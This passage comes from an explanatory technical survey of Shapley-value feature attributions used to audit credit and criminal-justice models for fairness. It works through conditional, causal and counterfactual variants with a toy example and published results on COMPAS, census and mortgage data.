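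The rest of the impact comes from prediction errors. Police rearrested Black defendants less often than COMPAS predicted and White defendants more often. On average, revealing that a defendant was Black lowered the actual outcome relative to the prediction by 3.6 percentage points, and revealing that a defendant was White raised it by 5.4 points. The differences were statistically significant when Mase and colleagues recalculated them with 1,000 random reweightings of the data.

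These errors are better evidence of a problem than the impact on predictions alone, because a perfectly accurate program would not produce them, but they don't identify a cause. Mase and colleagues cite Rudin, Wang and Coker, who found no evidence that COMPAS scores depend on race except through age and criminal history. Race could still have a nonzero cohort Shapley value, since it can carry information about both. Dividing the disparity among causal paths would require a causal model. Mase and colleagues also consider the Broward County data probably inadequate for judging the true merits of COMPAS, and use them mainly because other researchers have.

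### Conditional values on the running example

In the running example we know the causal model, so we can check what conditional credit responds to. With only two features, the conditional attribution to A is

φ_A = ½ (E[f | A = a] − E[f]) + ½ (f(a, x) − E[f | X = x]).

The first bracket compares the average score in the person's group with the average score of everyone. The second compares her own score with the average score of people who have the same X. Here are the results for all four kinds of person:

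| Person (A, X) | Blind: X | Direct: A + X | Compensating: X − 2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| (1, 3) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

For our usual applicant, with A = 1 and X = 3, A gets a credit of 0.5 in the blind model. The average score is 1 overall and 2 in group 1, so learning her group first raises her expected score by 1. Learning it after X adds nothing, so the credit is the average of 1 and 0. The blind model is not counterfactually fair, so the nonzero credit points to a real problem that the marginal value missed.

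For any model that ignores A, the second bracket is zero, because everyone with the same X gets the same score. This is also true if X is a set of features that we reveal together. A's credit is then zero for everyone exactly when the groups have the same mean score, which is demographic parity in means. An auditor could learn this just by comparing the groups' mean scores. Revealing the features one at a time, as in the COMPAS study, adds comparisons among people who match on some features but not others.

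The compensating model is counterfactually fair, and the applicant's credit for A is 0. But a person with A = 1 and U = −1 gets a credit of −0.5. Her X is 1, and at that value the model gives group 0 a score of 1 and group 1 a score of −1, so the expected score given X alone is 0. Adding A after X reveals that her U is −1, which lowers the expected score by 1. Adding A before X doesn't change the expected score, so the average over the two orders is −0.5.

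This credit measures what we learn about her from her group once we know X. An auditor might read it as a penalty for belonging to group 1, but she would also have scored −1 in group 0. The mean credit for A is −0.25 in group 1 and 0.25 in group 0, even though the model satisfies both counterfactual fairness and demographic parity.

The objection from Kumar and colleagues about redundant features also applies here. If the auditor of the blind model adds an exact copy of A as a column, the applicant's credit for A falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because A now gets credit only if it comes first among three features. With nine copies, it falls to 1/11. Her score and group don't change, so a lender could make race look unimportant by giving the auditor more proxies to include.

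If the model never receives A and the auditor has estimated the conditional averages accurately, a nonzero credit shows that the model's inputs carry information about A and that scores differ by group, at least among some people who match on some of the other features. That is a good reason to find out which inputs are responsible and whether the lender can justify using them.

A can receive this credit without having any effect on the score. Suppose a person's neighborhood determines both her group and the 2 extra points in X, and group membership itself has no effect on X. The four kinds of people would still be equally common, so every number in the table would stay the same, including the applicant's 0.5 from the blind model. But if she had belonged to group 0, her X and her score would both still have been 3, so the blind model would be counterfactually fair. Conditional values depend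 only on the model and the distribution of the data, which are identical in the two cases, so collecting more data of the same kind would not help the auditor tell the cases apart.

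## How can a causal graph be built into the attribution?

In the blind model, conditional Shapley values gave group membership a credit of 0.5 whether belonging to group 1 raised X or a person's neighborhood determined both. An auditor with a causal graph can separate these cases by changing the value function. In *Causal Shapley Values*, the value of a set S of features is the average prediction after an intervention gives them the person's own values:

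v(S) = E[f | do(X_S = x_S)].

We give everyone the person's values for the features in S, let the descendants of those features change in response, and average the model's output. All other features stay the same. Marginal sampling leaves the descendants unchanged too. Conditional sampling averages over people who already have the values in S, and those people may also differ in whatever caused those values.

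If the neighborhood determines both A and X, intervening on A does not change X, so A gets a credit of 0 in the blind model. If A raises X, the credit is 0.5.

### A chain and a common cause

*Causal Shapley Values* compares the methods on a model that outputs βX₂ and ignores X₁. Both features average zero, and the average of X₂ among cases with X₁ = x₁ is αx₁. This relationship could come from a chain, in which X₁ affects X₂. For example, the season (X₁) affects the temperature (X₂), and a model might predict bicycle rentals from temperature alone. The relationship could also come from a common cause, with neither feature affecting the other. For example, a genetic predisposition might cause both obesity (X₁) and sleep apnea (X₂), while a model predicts hours of sleep from apnea alone.

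| Method | Credit for X₁ in the chain | Credit for X₁ with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ |
| Causal | ½αβx₁ | 0 |

In the chain, where X₁ causes X₂, setting X₁ first moves the average of X₂ from 0 to αx₁, which changes the average prediction by αβx₁. Setting X₁ after X₂ changes nothing, because X₂ is already fixed. X₁'s credit is the average over these two orders, αβx₁/2. If X₁ and X₂ instead share a common cause, setting X₁ never changes X₂, so X₁ gets no credit. In every case, X₂ gets the rest of the prediction βx₂.

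The causal and conditional values agree in the chain only because the model ignores X₁. They can differ when a model uses both features, because learning X₂ tells us something about X₁ but setting X₂ does not.

The same paper applies the methods to two days in Washington, October 10 and December 3, 2012, when the temperature was about 13°C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, so the two explanations were nearly the same. Causal values also attributed part of the predictions to the season, and the explanations differed, as they should if 13°C is cool for October and mild for December.

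An analyst can sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and decide whether the features within each group share a hidden common cause or influence one another, without specifying the full graph. If all the features are in one group, the causal Shapley values equal the marginal ones when the features share a hidden common cause, and the conditional ones when they influence one another.

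### Direct and indirect parts

When we add a feature to S, its credit has two parts. The direct part is the change in the average prediction when the model receives the person's value for that feature and the absent features keep their current distribution. The indirect part is the further change when that value shifts the distribution of the absent features.

In the compensating model, X − 2A, the average score starts at 0. Our applicant has A = 1 and X = 3. If we add A first, the model receives A = 1 while X still averages 1, so the average score falls to −1. The average of X then rises to 2 in response to A, and the score returns to 0. The direct part is −1 and the indirect part is 1. If we add A after X, the score falls from 2 to 1. The direct part is again −1, but the indirect part is 0 because X is already fixed at 3.

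| | Blind: X | Direct: A + X | Compensating: X − 2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| v(A), after do(A = 1) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| v(X), after do(X = 3) | 3 | 3.5 | 2 |
| v(A, X), her actual score | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| **Credit for A, all orders** | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Direct part | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Indirect part | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Credit for A, A always first** | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Direct part | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
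| Indirect part | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the attribution averages over all feature orders, the −2A term counts in full in every order, but the 2 points it offsets count in only half of them, so a counterfactually fair model appears to penalize her.

Like conditional credit, indirect credit depends on which variables the auditor lists. Suppose a lender's model uses only the default rate at an applicant's college. If the auditor lists race and the default rate, race gets half of the indirect effect. If the auditor also lists the college, race gets this credit only in orderings where it comes first among the three variables, so its share falls to a third.

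### Adding causes before effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige, in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, avoid this dilution by counting only some of the orders. In their causes-first version, every known cause comes before its effects. The credits still satisfy efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom, but not symmetry, which Frye and colleagues consider too restrictive here. If one feature completely determines another, the two carry the same information, and symmetry forces them to share the credit equally even when an analyst would rather give it all to the cause.

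When A always comes first, its credits for our applicant in the three models are 1, 1.5 and 0, so the compensating model passes. These credits are half of A's average total effects, which are 2, 3 and 0, because the baseline is the whole population, half of which already belongs to group 1. More generally, if A shares no causes with the other features, A's credit for a member of group 1 is its average total effect multiplied by the other group's share of the population.

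Frye and colleagues use conditional averages rather than interventions. If A comes first, its credit is E[f | A = a] − E[f], so a credit of zero for everyone again means only demographic parity in means. In the running example, both methods give A the same credit because A and X have no common cause. But if the neighborhood determines both group and X, the compensating model would have given our applicant a score of 3 instead of 1 had they been in group 0. Conditional averages still give A a credit of 0 in this case, while interventions give it −1.

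An experiment by Frye and colleagues with census data shows how much the order can matter. A neural network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and they placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. They averaged the credits over everyone, so the credits divide up the model's accuracy rather than a single prediction. Sex received a fairly small credit when all orders counted, but the largest of any feature, roughly 3 percent of accuracy, when causes came first. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model also uses. Credits for accuracy have no direction, so they don't show which sex the model favors.

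An auditor can also reverse the order to test for discrimination, first adding the variables through which the attribute may legitimately act and then checking whether the attribute still adds anything. In one simulated admissions dataset, the university admitted 62 percent of men and 38 percent of women, and the gap arose only because more women applied to the competitive department. In another, men also received unrecorded referrals from other men, and the rates were 64 and 36 percent. When department was added before gender, gender received zero credit in the first dataset and clearly nonzero credit in the second.

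This test can't be unambiguous in general, although Frye and colleagues describe it that way. Makhlouf and colleagues cite a proof that we can't always tell from observational data whether a predictor discriminates in this sense, even if we know which variables to permit. Gender's credit is computed from the same kind of data, so we can't use it to decide those cases either.

Putting A first can also hide its influence completely. *Causal Shapley Values* gives an example with two independent features, A and X, that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. When credit is averaged over all orders, A gets ¼ if the person scores 1 and −¼ if she scores 0. When A has to come first, it gets 0 for everyone, because the average score is ½ in both groups, and X gets all the credit. The paper treats this as a stability problem, since adding an arrow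 of zero strength from A to X is enough to change the credits. It is more serious for a fairness audit, because changing A would flip every person's score.

### The average person and the actual person

An intervention such as do(A = 1) applies to everyone, whatever their background variables, and v(S) averages over all those people. The average can stay the same while individual scores change.

The alternative equation for the running example sets X to U in group 0 and to 2 − U in group 1. X has the same distribution under do(A = 0) as it had with the original equation, and likewise under do(A = 1), so every causal Shapley value is unchanged. When A comes first in the ordering, its credit in the compensating model is still 0 for everyone, but the model is not counterfactually fair under this equation. The zero credit shows only that the model is fair on average, which is the weaker criterion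 that Kusner and colleagues rejected.

The CF-Shapley value, which Sharma and colleagues designed for their advertising metric, instead holds the individual's own background variables u fixed. They point out that do-Shapley values, another name for causal Shapley values, describe average effects and cannot explain one day's change. Their method starts from the actual values and moves the inputs one at a time to reference values:

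φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ Y_S(u) − Y_{S ∪ {i}}(u) ], summed over all sets S that do not contain i.

Here n is the number of inputs, and Y_S(u) is the output when the inputs in S have their reference values and everything downstream responds according to the same u.

We can apply this to our applicant under the original equation, X = 2A + U, with her counterfactual twin (0, 1) as the reference. Her U is 1, so setting A to 0 is enough to lower X to 1.

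| | Blind: X | Direct: A + X | Compensating: X − 2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| A set to 0, X responds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X set to 1, A stays at 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Both set | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for A | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Credit for X | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The credits sum to the same total effects as in an ordinary Shapley attribution against her twin, but they are divided differently because A now gets part of the credit for the change in X that it causes. A's credit still makes the compensating model look unfair, but if A always comes first in the ordering, it gets the whole total effect (2, 3 and 0). Under the alternative equation, the A-first credit in the compensating model is 2 for our applicant and −2 for the person with A = 1 and X = 1, so the unfairness is visible for both people.

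This approach requires knowing u. Sharma and colleagues assume that each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, so they can recover the noise by subtraction. No data could rule out the alternative equation, but this assumption does.

### Splitting a gap between groups

An auditor may start from a gap between groups instead of one person's score. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) showed how to divide such a gap into direct, indirect and spurious effects, and *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) restates the result. W stands for the features that A may affect, f₁ for a person's score if A were 1, f₀ for her score if A were 0, and f₁,W₀ for her score if A were 1 but W had the values it would have under A = 0.

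- Direct effect: DE = E[f₁,W₀ | A = 0] − E[f₀ | A = 0]
- Indirect effect: IE = E[f₁,W₀ | A = 0] − E[f₁ | A = 0]
- Spurious effect: SE = E[f₁ | A = 0] − E[f₁ | A = 1]

The gap is then

E[f | A = 1] − E[f | A = 0] = DE − IE − SE.

Changing A from 0 to 1 for the people in group 0, while holding W fixed, changes their average score by DE. Letting W respond to the new A then changes the average by a further −IE. Replacing these people with the actual members of group 1 changes it by −SE. A is 1 both before and after this last step, so the change comes entirely from differences between the people.

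In the earlier case, A and U have a common cause, and U is 1 for three quarters of group 1 but one quarter of group 0. The compensating model's gap of 1 consists of a direct step of −2, an indirect step of 2 and a spurious step of 1. Shapley values against the opposite group would give −2 to A and 3 to X. The value for X combines the effect of A on X with a difference in U that A did not cause.

Plečko and Bareinboim apply the decomposition to COMPAS, comparing White defendants in Broward County with everyone else. Juvenile offenses, prior offenses and the degree of the charge are the features that race may affect. Age and gender account for the spurious part. The steps are in percentage points:

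| Step | COMPAS prediction of reoffending | Actual reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.0 | −0.1 |
| Indirect | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| Spurious | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Total gap | 17.5 | 8.2 |

The 95 percent intervals exclude zero for every step except the direct one in actual reoffending. Plečko and Bareinboim propose that a forbidden step should be zero in the predictions and a permitted step should be as large as in the actual outcomes. In their example, a court permits only the spurious step. COMPAS passes on that step, because its two values, 3.8 and 3.2, do not differ significantly, but fails on the other two steps.

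COMPAS does not receive race as an input, so a "direct" effect here can only mean one that does not pass through the recorded features. The decomposition also assumes no hidden common causes apart from whatever relates race to age and gender.

The size of a step can depend on when we take it. Makhlouf and colleagues invent a hiring example with six men and six women, and list what would have happened to each person in each counterfactual world. The employer hires four of the men and three of the women. Five of the women would have been hired had they been men. If the employer then saw them as women, but their education and hobbies stayed as they would have been for men, four would be hired, so the direct step is −1/6. If we also let education and hobbies change with gender, we return to the actual three, and the indirect step is another −1/6.

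But Makhlouf and colleagues report an indirect effect of 0. They let education and hobbies respond while the employer still sees a man, and five women are still hired. The discrepancy comes from one woman, who would have been hired if either the employer had seen a man or her education and hobby had been those she would have had as a man. A Shapley value averages over the two orders, which gives −1/4 to the direct path and −1/12 to the indirect one.

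### Paths as players

In *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*, Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021) do this averaging for a whole graph. The players in their game are the paths from A to the prediction, not the features. To find the value of a set of paths for one person, they send her actual A along those paths and a randomly drawn A along the others, then recalculate each feature along the way, keeping her own regression errors. They average each path's credit within each group and subtract one group's average from the other's. By the efficiency axiom, these differences add up to the demographic parity gap.

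They tested this on health survey data from 14,704 people, with a model that predicted survival over 15 years. These are some of the contributions to the gap between White people and everyone else:

| Path from race to the prediction | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Through economic status | 0.0324 |
| Through blood pressure | 0.0126 |
| Through sedimentation rate (a blood test for inflammation) | 0.0060 |
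| Through economic status, then sedimentation rate | 0.0031 |
| Through blood cell counts | −0.0082 |

Feature-level methods must assign the path through both economic status and sedimentation rate to one of the two features or split it between them. With causes-first Shapley values, economic status received 0.0355, the sum of its own path and the shared one, and sedimentation rate received 0.0061. With marginal values, they received 0.0318 and 0.0099. Separating the paths is useful because a public health agency might respond differently to each.

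Pan and colleagues also include paths that are not causal, such as one where another feature affects both A and the prediction. Path-specific effects are not meant to explain the part of a gap that comes from these paths. On COMPAS, the sum of the path-specific effects differed from the gap by 59 or 66 percent, depending on the model, while the sum of the path contributions differed from it by 6 or 15 percent. But a contribution from a non-causal path is not an effect of A, so an auditor testing counterfactual fairness should leave it out.

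If the direction of an arrow between two features is unknown, the method may have to merge them. For instance, "Economic status" in the table combines a poverty index with eligibility for food programs.

### What exact computation makes feasible

Causal Shapley values for d features require the average outcome under 2ᵈ different interventions. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by skipping redundant interventions. In the blind model, for example, setting both A and X gives the same result as setting X alone, because A acts only through X. The paper calls a set irreducible if none of its members is redundant in this way. Its algorithm finds all the irreducible sets in time proportional to their number, r, which is between d and 2ᵈ depending on the graph.

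Witter and colleagues counted the irreducible sets for 156 real datasets and found that their number, r, was often far below 2ᵈ. They learned the causal graphs from the data because none were known, so the results show how fast the method is but not whether its attributions are correct.

If r is too large, the method can stop after a fixed number of interventions and return an estimate. With close to r interventions, its estimates were several orders of magnitude more accurate than those of earlier methods, and with r interventions they were exact. The earlier methods were still inexact after twice as many interventions.

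Hidden common causes can prevent the data and the graph from determining the attribution. Witter and colleagues also make it much easier to check for this problem in advance. They prove that if all d interventions on single features are identifiable, then every combination of them is too, so an analyst needs to check only those d.

The savings are smaller for an audit of a model than for a study of a real-world outcome. A direct input to the model is never redundant, because no other feature can block its effect on the prediction, so a model that responds to k inputs has at least 2ᵏ irreducible sets. With 20 inputs, that is more than a million for each applicant. The auditor saves work only on variables that the model doesn't receive, such as race in a blind model.

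## Does a zero attribution or an equal group average show that a model is fair?

A model can have an attribution of zero for the protected attribute and equal average scores in the two groups, and still give every person a different score from the one they would have received in the other group. An auditor without a causal graph may look for these two common signs of fairness because they are simpler to check.

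### Training a model to ignore sex

Begley and colleagues examined the first sign with what they call fairness Shapley values, which divide the gap between two groups' mean predictions among the features. They replace the model's output f(x) with

g(x) = f(x) / P(A = 0) for a person in group 0, and g(x) = −f(x) / P(A = 1) for a person in group 1,

and compute each person's marginal Shapley values for g. The sign and the divisor come from the person's real group, even in rows where the calculation has overwritten A. They then average each feature's values over the whole population. Group 1 makes up a share P(A = 1) of the population, so dividing by that share turns its part of the average into −E[f | A = 1]. Group 0's part becomes E[f | A = 0] in the same way. The starting values, with no features known, cancel between the groups. The fairness Shapley values therefore add up to

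E[f | A = 0] − E[f | A = 1],

which is the demographic parity gap in means.

Their experiment trained a small neural network on the Adult census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it for another 200 batches with a penalty on any change in its output when only the sex input changed. The size of that change equals the size of sex's attribution when the reference is a copy of the same person with sex flipped, so the penalty pushed the attribution toward zero. The idea came from Dimanov and co-authors, who had shown that a developer can suppress an attribution this way with little effect on the predictions.

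The retrained network no longer responded to sex, and sex's fairness Shapley value was zero. But its predictions matched the original network's on over 98 percent of test cases, with the same accuracy, and the gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The attribution had shifted to marital status and to "relationship", which records, for example, whether someone is a husband or a wife. Retraining increased the weight on proxies for the same reason that deleting the attribute does.

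Begley and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot keep unfairness out of the sum of the fairness Shapley values, because the sum equals the gap. This is true of a gap in means, but the retraining did manipulate the breakdown by feature. The breakdown also depends on the method. Marital status contributed heavily to the gap in the original network, but *Shapley meets Rawls*, which analyzes the same census data with a different value function, finds that marital status works against men.

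A nonzero attribution for sex isn't conclusive either. In another experiment, Begley and colleagues added a correction to the original network and trained it to bring the groups' predictions together. In the corrected model, sex and relationship made opposite contributions to the gap that almost perfectly balanced those of marital status and other features. The model used sex to cancel the effect of proxies, as the compensating model does.

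### Zero for an attribute that still predicts the score

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) prove in *Beyond Demographic Parity* that a linear model with independent features satisfies demographic parity exactly when the protected attribute gets zero attribution for everyone. The attribution is the attribute's weight times its distance from its average, so it is zero for everyone only if the weight is zero. Because the features are independent, no other input can act as a proxy. Few lenders could rely on this result for race, because race is rarely independent of the other features.

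Their counterexample drops the independence. Suppose X₁ is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the protected attribute is the square of X₁, so the two groups have the values 1 and 4. In the simplest version, the model outputs X₁. The protected attribute gets a marginal credit of zero because the model ignores it. Its conditional credit is half the average of X₁ in the person's group, which is also zero because the positive and negative values cancel.

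But the scores are −1 and 1 in one group and −2 and 2 in the other. A lender that approved everyone with a score above 1.5 would accept half of the second group and nobody from the first. The conditional credit does not reflect this because, for a model that ignores the attribute, it depends on the difference between the groups' means, not on the difference in their spread.

The counterexample has no causal model, but we can add one. Suppose X₁ equals U in the first group and 2U in the second, where U is −1 or 1. Everyone would then get a different score in the other group, so the model is not counterfactually fair. The causal Shapley value of group membership is still zero, because intervening on group membership leaves the average of X₁ at zero.

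### Predicting group membership from the attributions

Under Mougan and colleagues' definition, a model satisfies equal treatment if people's attributions, taken jointly, are statistically independent of their group. Since a person's attributions add up to her prediction minus a constant, equal treatment implies demographic parity.

A model can satisfy parity and still treat groups unequally. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a model that favors a group through one feature and disadvantages it through another, so the two biases cancel in the final predictions. The groups then have the same distribution of scores but different distributions of attributions.

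The test has three steps:

1. Train the model on a third of the data, or take an existing model.
2. Compute attributions for the people in another third, and train a second classifier, the inspector, to predict their group from the attributions.
3. Use the remaining third to measure the inspector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

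Mougan and colleagues applied this to US census data from California. These are some of their comparisons between racial groups, alongside the AUC of a classifier that sees only the predictions:

| Predicted outcome | Groups | AUC from attributions | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian and Other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
| Employment | Black and Other | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Long commute | Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
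| Same address as last year | Asian and Mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |

In the last three rows, the predictions reveal almost nothing about a person's group, but the attributions reveal quite a lot.

They also compared marginal and conditional attributions, using linear models and one pair of groups (White and Other). The AUCs were 0.736 for income, 0.748 for employment, 0.691 for address and 0.791 for commuting, and switching between the two methods changed them by at most about one millionth. The income inspector's coefficients barely changed either, which suggests that the two methods produced almost the same attributions on these data.

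That won't always happen. In the blind model, the marginal attributions to X are −2 and 0 in group 0, and 0 and 2 in group 1. The inspector can't separate the two people with an attribution of 0, so its AUC is 0.875. The conditional attributions are −1.5 and 0.5 in group 0, and −0.5 and 1.5 in group 1. All four values differ, so a flexible enough inspector could identify everyone's group.

The inspector is not given the protected attribute's own attribution, which would reveal the group in any linear model that used the attribute. Leaving it out weakens the guarantee of parity. If a model outputs A plus a feature that is independent of A, the feature's attributions contain no information about the group, so the AUC is 0.5 even though group 1 scores one point higher on average.

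With marginal attributions, the AUC is 0.875 for the blind, direct and compensating models because X has a weight of 1 in all three. The test therefore can't distinguish the counterfactually fair model from the other two.

We think Ferrara goes too far in writing that an inspector that beats chance proves that the model treats the groups differently. The blind model applies one formula to everyone, and the inspector succeeds only because the groups have different values of X. Mougan and colleagues use blind peer review as an example of equal treatment, since reviewers who don't know an author's country can judge only the paper. But if the quality of submissions differed between countries, those same reviewers would fail the test for equal treatment.

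An AUC of 0.5 can also mean that the inspector missed a difference between the groups. Mougan and colleagues give an example in which X₁ and X₂ are independent coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and the model outputs X₁ − X₂. One group contains everyone whose coins match, and the other contains everyone else. Identifying someone's group requires both features' attributions, since either one alone gives no information about it. A logistic regression, the kind of inspector they mostly used, would find nothing, because it can only add up separate effects of the two attributions. In practice, too, the result depends on the inspector, and for one of their models the AUC ranged from 0.634 with a decision tree to 0.821 with logistic regression.

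### A fourth model

We can add a fourth model to the running example, where X = 2A + U. The new model outputs U for members of group 1 and −U for members of group 0. If U measures how reliably people repay their debts, a lender that uses this model favors reliable people in group 1 and unreliable people in group 0.

| Person (A, X) | U | Score | Score in the other group | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
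| (0, −1) | −1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

Half of each group scores 1 and the other half scores −1, so the model satisfies demographic parity across the full score distribution, not only in the mean. But changing A moves every person's score by 2.

The attributions also look fair. With marginal sampling, A and X each get half of a person's score, so both attributions are ½ for half of each group and −½ for the other half. The model therefore satisfies equal treatment, even if the inspector's inputs include A's own attribution. Both fairness Shapley values are zero, and conditional sampling gives A an attribution of zero for every person.

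The marginal attribution to A isn't zero yet, but the lender can easily make it zero by switching to the formula |X − 1| − 1, which gives all four people the same scores as before without using A. People score higher the further their X is from the population average, which means a low U in group 0 and a high U in group 1. The marginal, conditional and causal attributions to A are now all zero, and the groups have identical score distributions.

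Comparing each person with their counterfactual twin does reveal the problem. The attributions sum to 2 for our usual applicant, with A = 1 and X = 3, and to −2 for the other kind of person in group 1. But an auditor who averaged these sums over the group would again get zero.

### Is counterfactual fairness basically demographic parity?

The fourth model seems to be a counterexample to Rosenblatt and Witter's claim that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity. Only one half of their argument is useful to an auditor.

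Counterfactual fairness implies parity if the background variables U have the same distribution in both groups. If we moved everyone in group 0 to group 1, a counterfactually fair predictor would give them the same distribution of predictions as before. Because U has the same distribution in both groups, their predictions after the move would also have the same distribution as those of the actual members of group 1. The two groups' original predictions must therefore have the same distribution.

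This argument assumes that U is independent of A and that the predictor uses nothing else that differs between the groups, such as a cause of A. Rosenblatt and Witter consider the independence essential, because otherwise a person's supposed merit would depend on race or sex. Silva denies that counterfactual fairness requires it. When both assumptions hold, a predictor that fails parity is not counterfactually fair, and an auditor can check parity without knowing the equation for X.

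The second half goes from parity to counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies parity and use its output as the background variable. Parity makes this output independent of A, so a new predictor that repeats it can't change when A changes. The new predictor is therefore counterfactually fair.

When we apply the recipe to the fourth model, we treat the score itself as a fixed trait of the person, W. To fit the data, X must then equal −W in group 0 and 2 + W in group 1, which is the alternative equation we used earlier, with U = −W. The recipe therefore makes the fourth model fair by replacing the causal model.

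| Equation for X | Compensating model | Fourth model |
|---|---|---|
| X = 2A + U | Counterfactually fair | Unfair |
| X = U in group 0, 2 − U in group 1 | Unfair | Counterfactually fair |

Both predictors satisfy parity under either equation. The theorem therefore shows that a predictor with parity is fair under some causal model, but an auditor needs it to be fair under the one that describes the applicants. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity need not imply counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model, and they present their result as applying when they can build their own. The proof works with that restriction, but it doesn't support their paper's title. Silva calls the mistake reification, which here means treating a mathematical construction as a real cause.

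His own counterexample shows how much depends on the causal model. He scores people by (X − μ_A)/σ_A, the distance of X from their group's mean in standard deviations. If X has a normal distribution in each group, this score satisfies parity. Suppose the values of X that a person would have in group 0 and in group 1 are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If she scores z in her own group, her score in the other group would have mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ².

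If ρ is 1, her score stays at z and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ is 0.5, someone two standard deviations above her own group's mean would, in the other group, be on average only one standard deviation above that group's mean. As with the equation for X, neither surveys nor experiments can determine ρ. In the running example, the correlation ρ is 1 under the original equation and −1 under the alternative.

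Silva also describes a case in which parity is enough. If X = A + ε, with the same ε whichever group the person belongs to, then any predictor that is linear in A and X and satisfies parity depends only on ε. The blind, direct and compensating models are linear, and X = 2A + U has the same structure, so the two definitions agreed on all three. The fourth model satisfies parity but is not linear in A and X.

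Rosenblatt and Witter discuss a predictor much like the fourth model. It predicts success for short people who are charming and for tall people who are not. They count it as counterfactually fair because each person has an even chance of being charming, and therefore an even chance of success at either height. Their reasoning holds under the ordinary definition only because nothing in their example reveals who is charming. In the running example, A and X reveal U, so the lender knows which people would gain from changing groups and which would lose. Silva separately objects that exactly one of the two people in Rosenblatt and Witter's example is charming, and counterfactual fairness does not consider links between individuals.

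They also compared prediction methods on the law school data. One benchmark measures how many standard deviations each student's score is from the average for their group, then gives the student the same relative position in the whole population. Its root mean squared error was 0.919, against 0.936 for a method that estimates a student's underlying knowledge from a causal model. Their version of the remainder method from Kusner and colleagues had a lower error, 0.908, but its predictions clearly differed between groups.

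Rosenblatt and Witter prefer the simple benchmark because of these results. Silva replies that a group difference in the remainders may only mean that the causal model was wrong, which is not a fault in the definition. The benchmark is also nearly the same as the score in his counterexample, so it is counterfactually fair only if students would keep their relative position in another group, and we can't tell from the error figures whether they would.

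### Equal credit decisions with different attributions

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* looks for unequal attributions behind equal credit decisions by comparing matched pairs of people who belong to different groups but have similar finances and the same actual outcome. It computes the attributions with integrated gradients, which moves in a straight line from a reference point to the person's features and credits each feature for its effect on the score along the way. Like Shapley values, these attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the reference score.

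Both people in a pair need the same reference point. In the study's example, the first person earns $60,000 and her group averages $50,000, while her match earns $62,000 and his group averages $55,000. If each person is compared with their own group, their incomes are $10,000 and $7,000 above their group averages, and the person with the lower income gets more credit for income even if the model weighs income identically for both. With $50,000 as the reference for both, the differences are $10,000 and $12,000.

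The study tested an ordinary neural network and five established fairness methods on 2024 US mortgage data. With each, about half of the people received the same decision as their match but substantially different attributions. The ordinary network and two of the fairness methods had almost no gap in error rates between White and non-White applicants (0.006 or less), so equal outcomes did not guarantee similar attributions. On the older German Credit data, the share of people with the same decision but substantially different attributions was about 90 percent for three of the fairness methods. But those methods had gaps in error rates of 0.18 to 0.34, so they are weaker examples of fair outcomes.

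The study calls these cases hidden bias, in which a model reaches the same decision for different reasons. But the matched people are real people, who can differ in features that the matching ignores, such as neighborhood. A model that gave neighborhood the same weight for everyone would also produce different attributions for matched people who live in different neighborhoods.

The study's remedy is to penalize differences in attributions during training. On German Credit, this penalty alone reduced the gap in error rates to exactly zero, and the study suggests that consistent reasoning naturally leads to fair outcomes. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.8235. A model that approved everyone would have the same F1 score and also no gap in error rates. About 70 percent of the people in German Credit are good risks, so such a model would have a precision of 0.7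 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 2 × 0.7 / 1.7 = 0.8235.

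## Where do counterfactual reference points come from, and how wrong can they be?

No lender has records of what its applicants would have been like if they had belonged to another group. An auditor who wants to compare applicants with these counterfactual versions has to compute them from a causal model, and mistakes in that model carry over into the audit.

### Computing a twin

Our usual applicant has A = 1 and X = 3, so the auditor infers U = 1 from the equation X = 2A + U. The auditor then sets A to 0 and recomputes X, which gives the twin (A, X) = (0, 1).

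Real data don't include the equations that generated them, so Kusner and colleagues had to decide how race and sex affect students' earlier grades and entrance exam scores in the law-school data. They describe three levels of assumption, each stronger than the one before.

- Level 1 uses only recorded features that race and sex do not affect. It requires no equations and no twins, but the law-school data had no such features.
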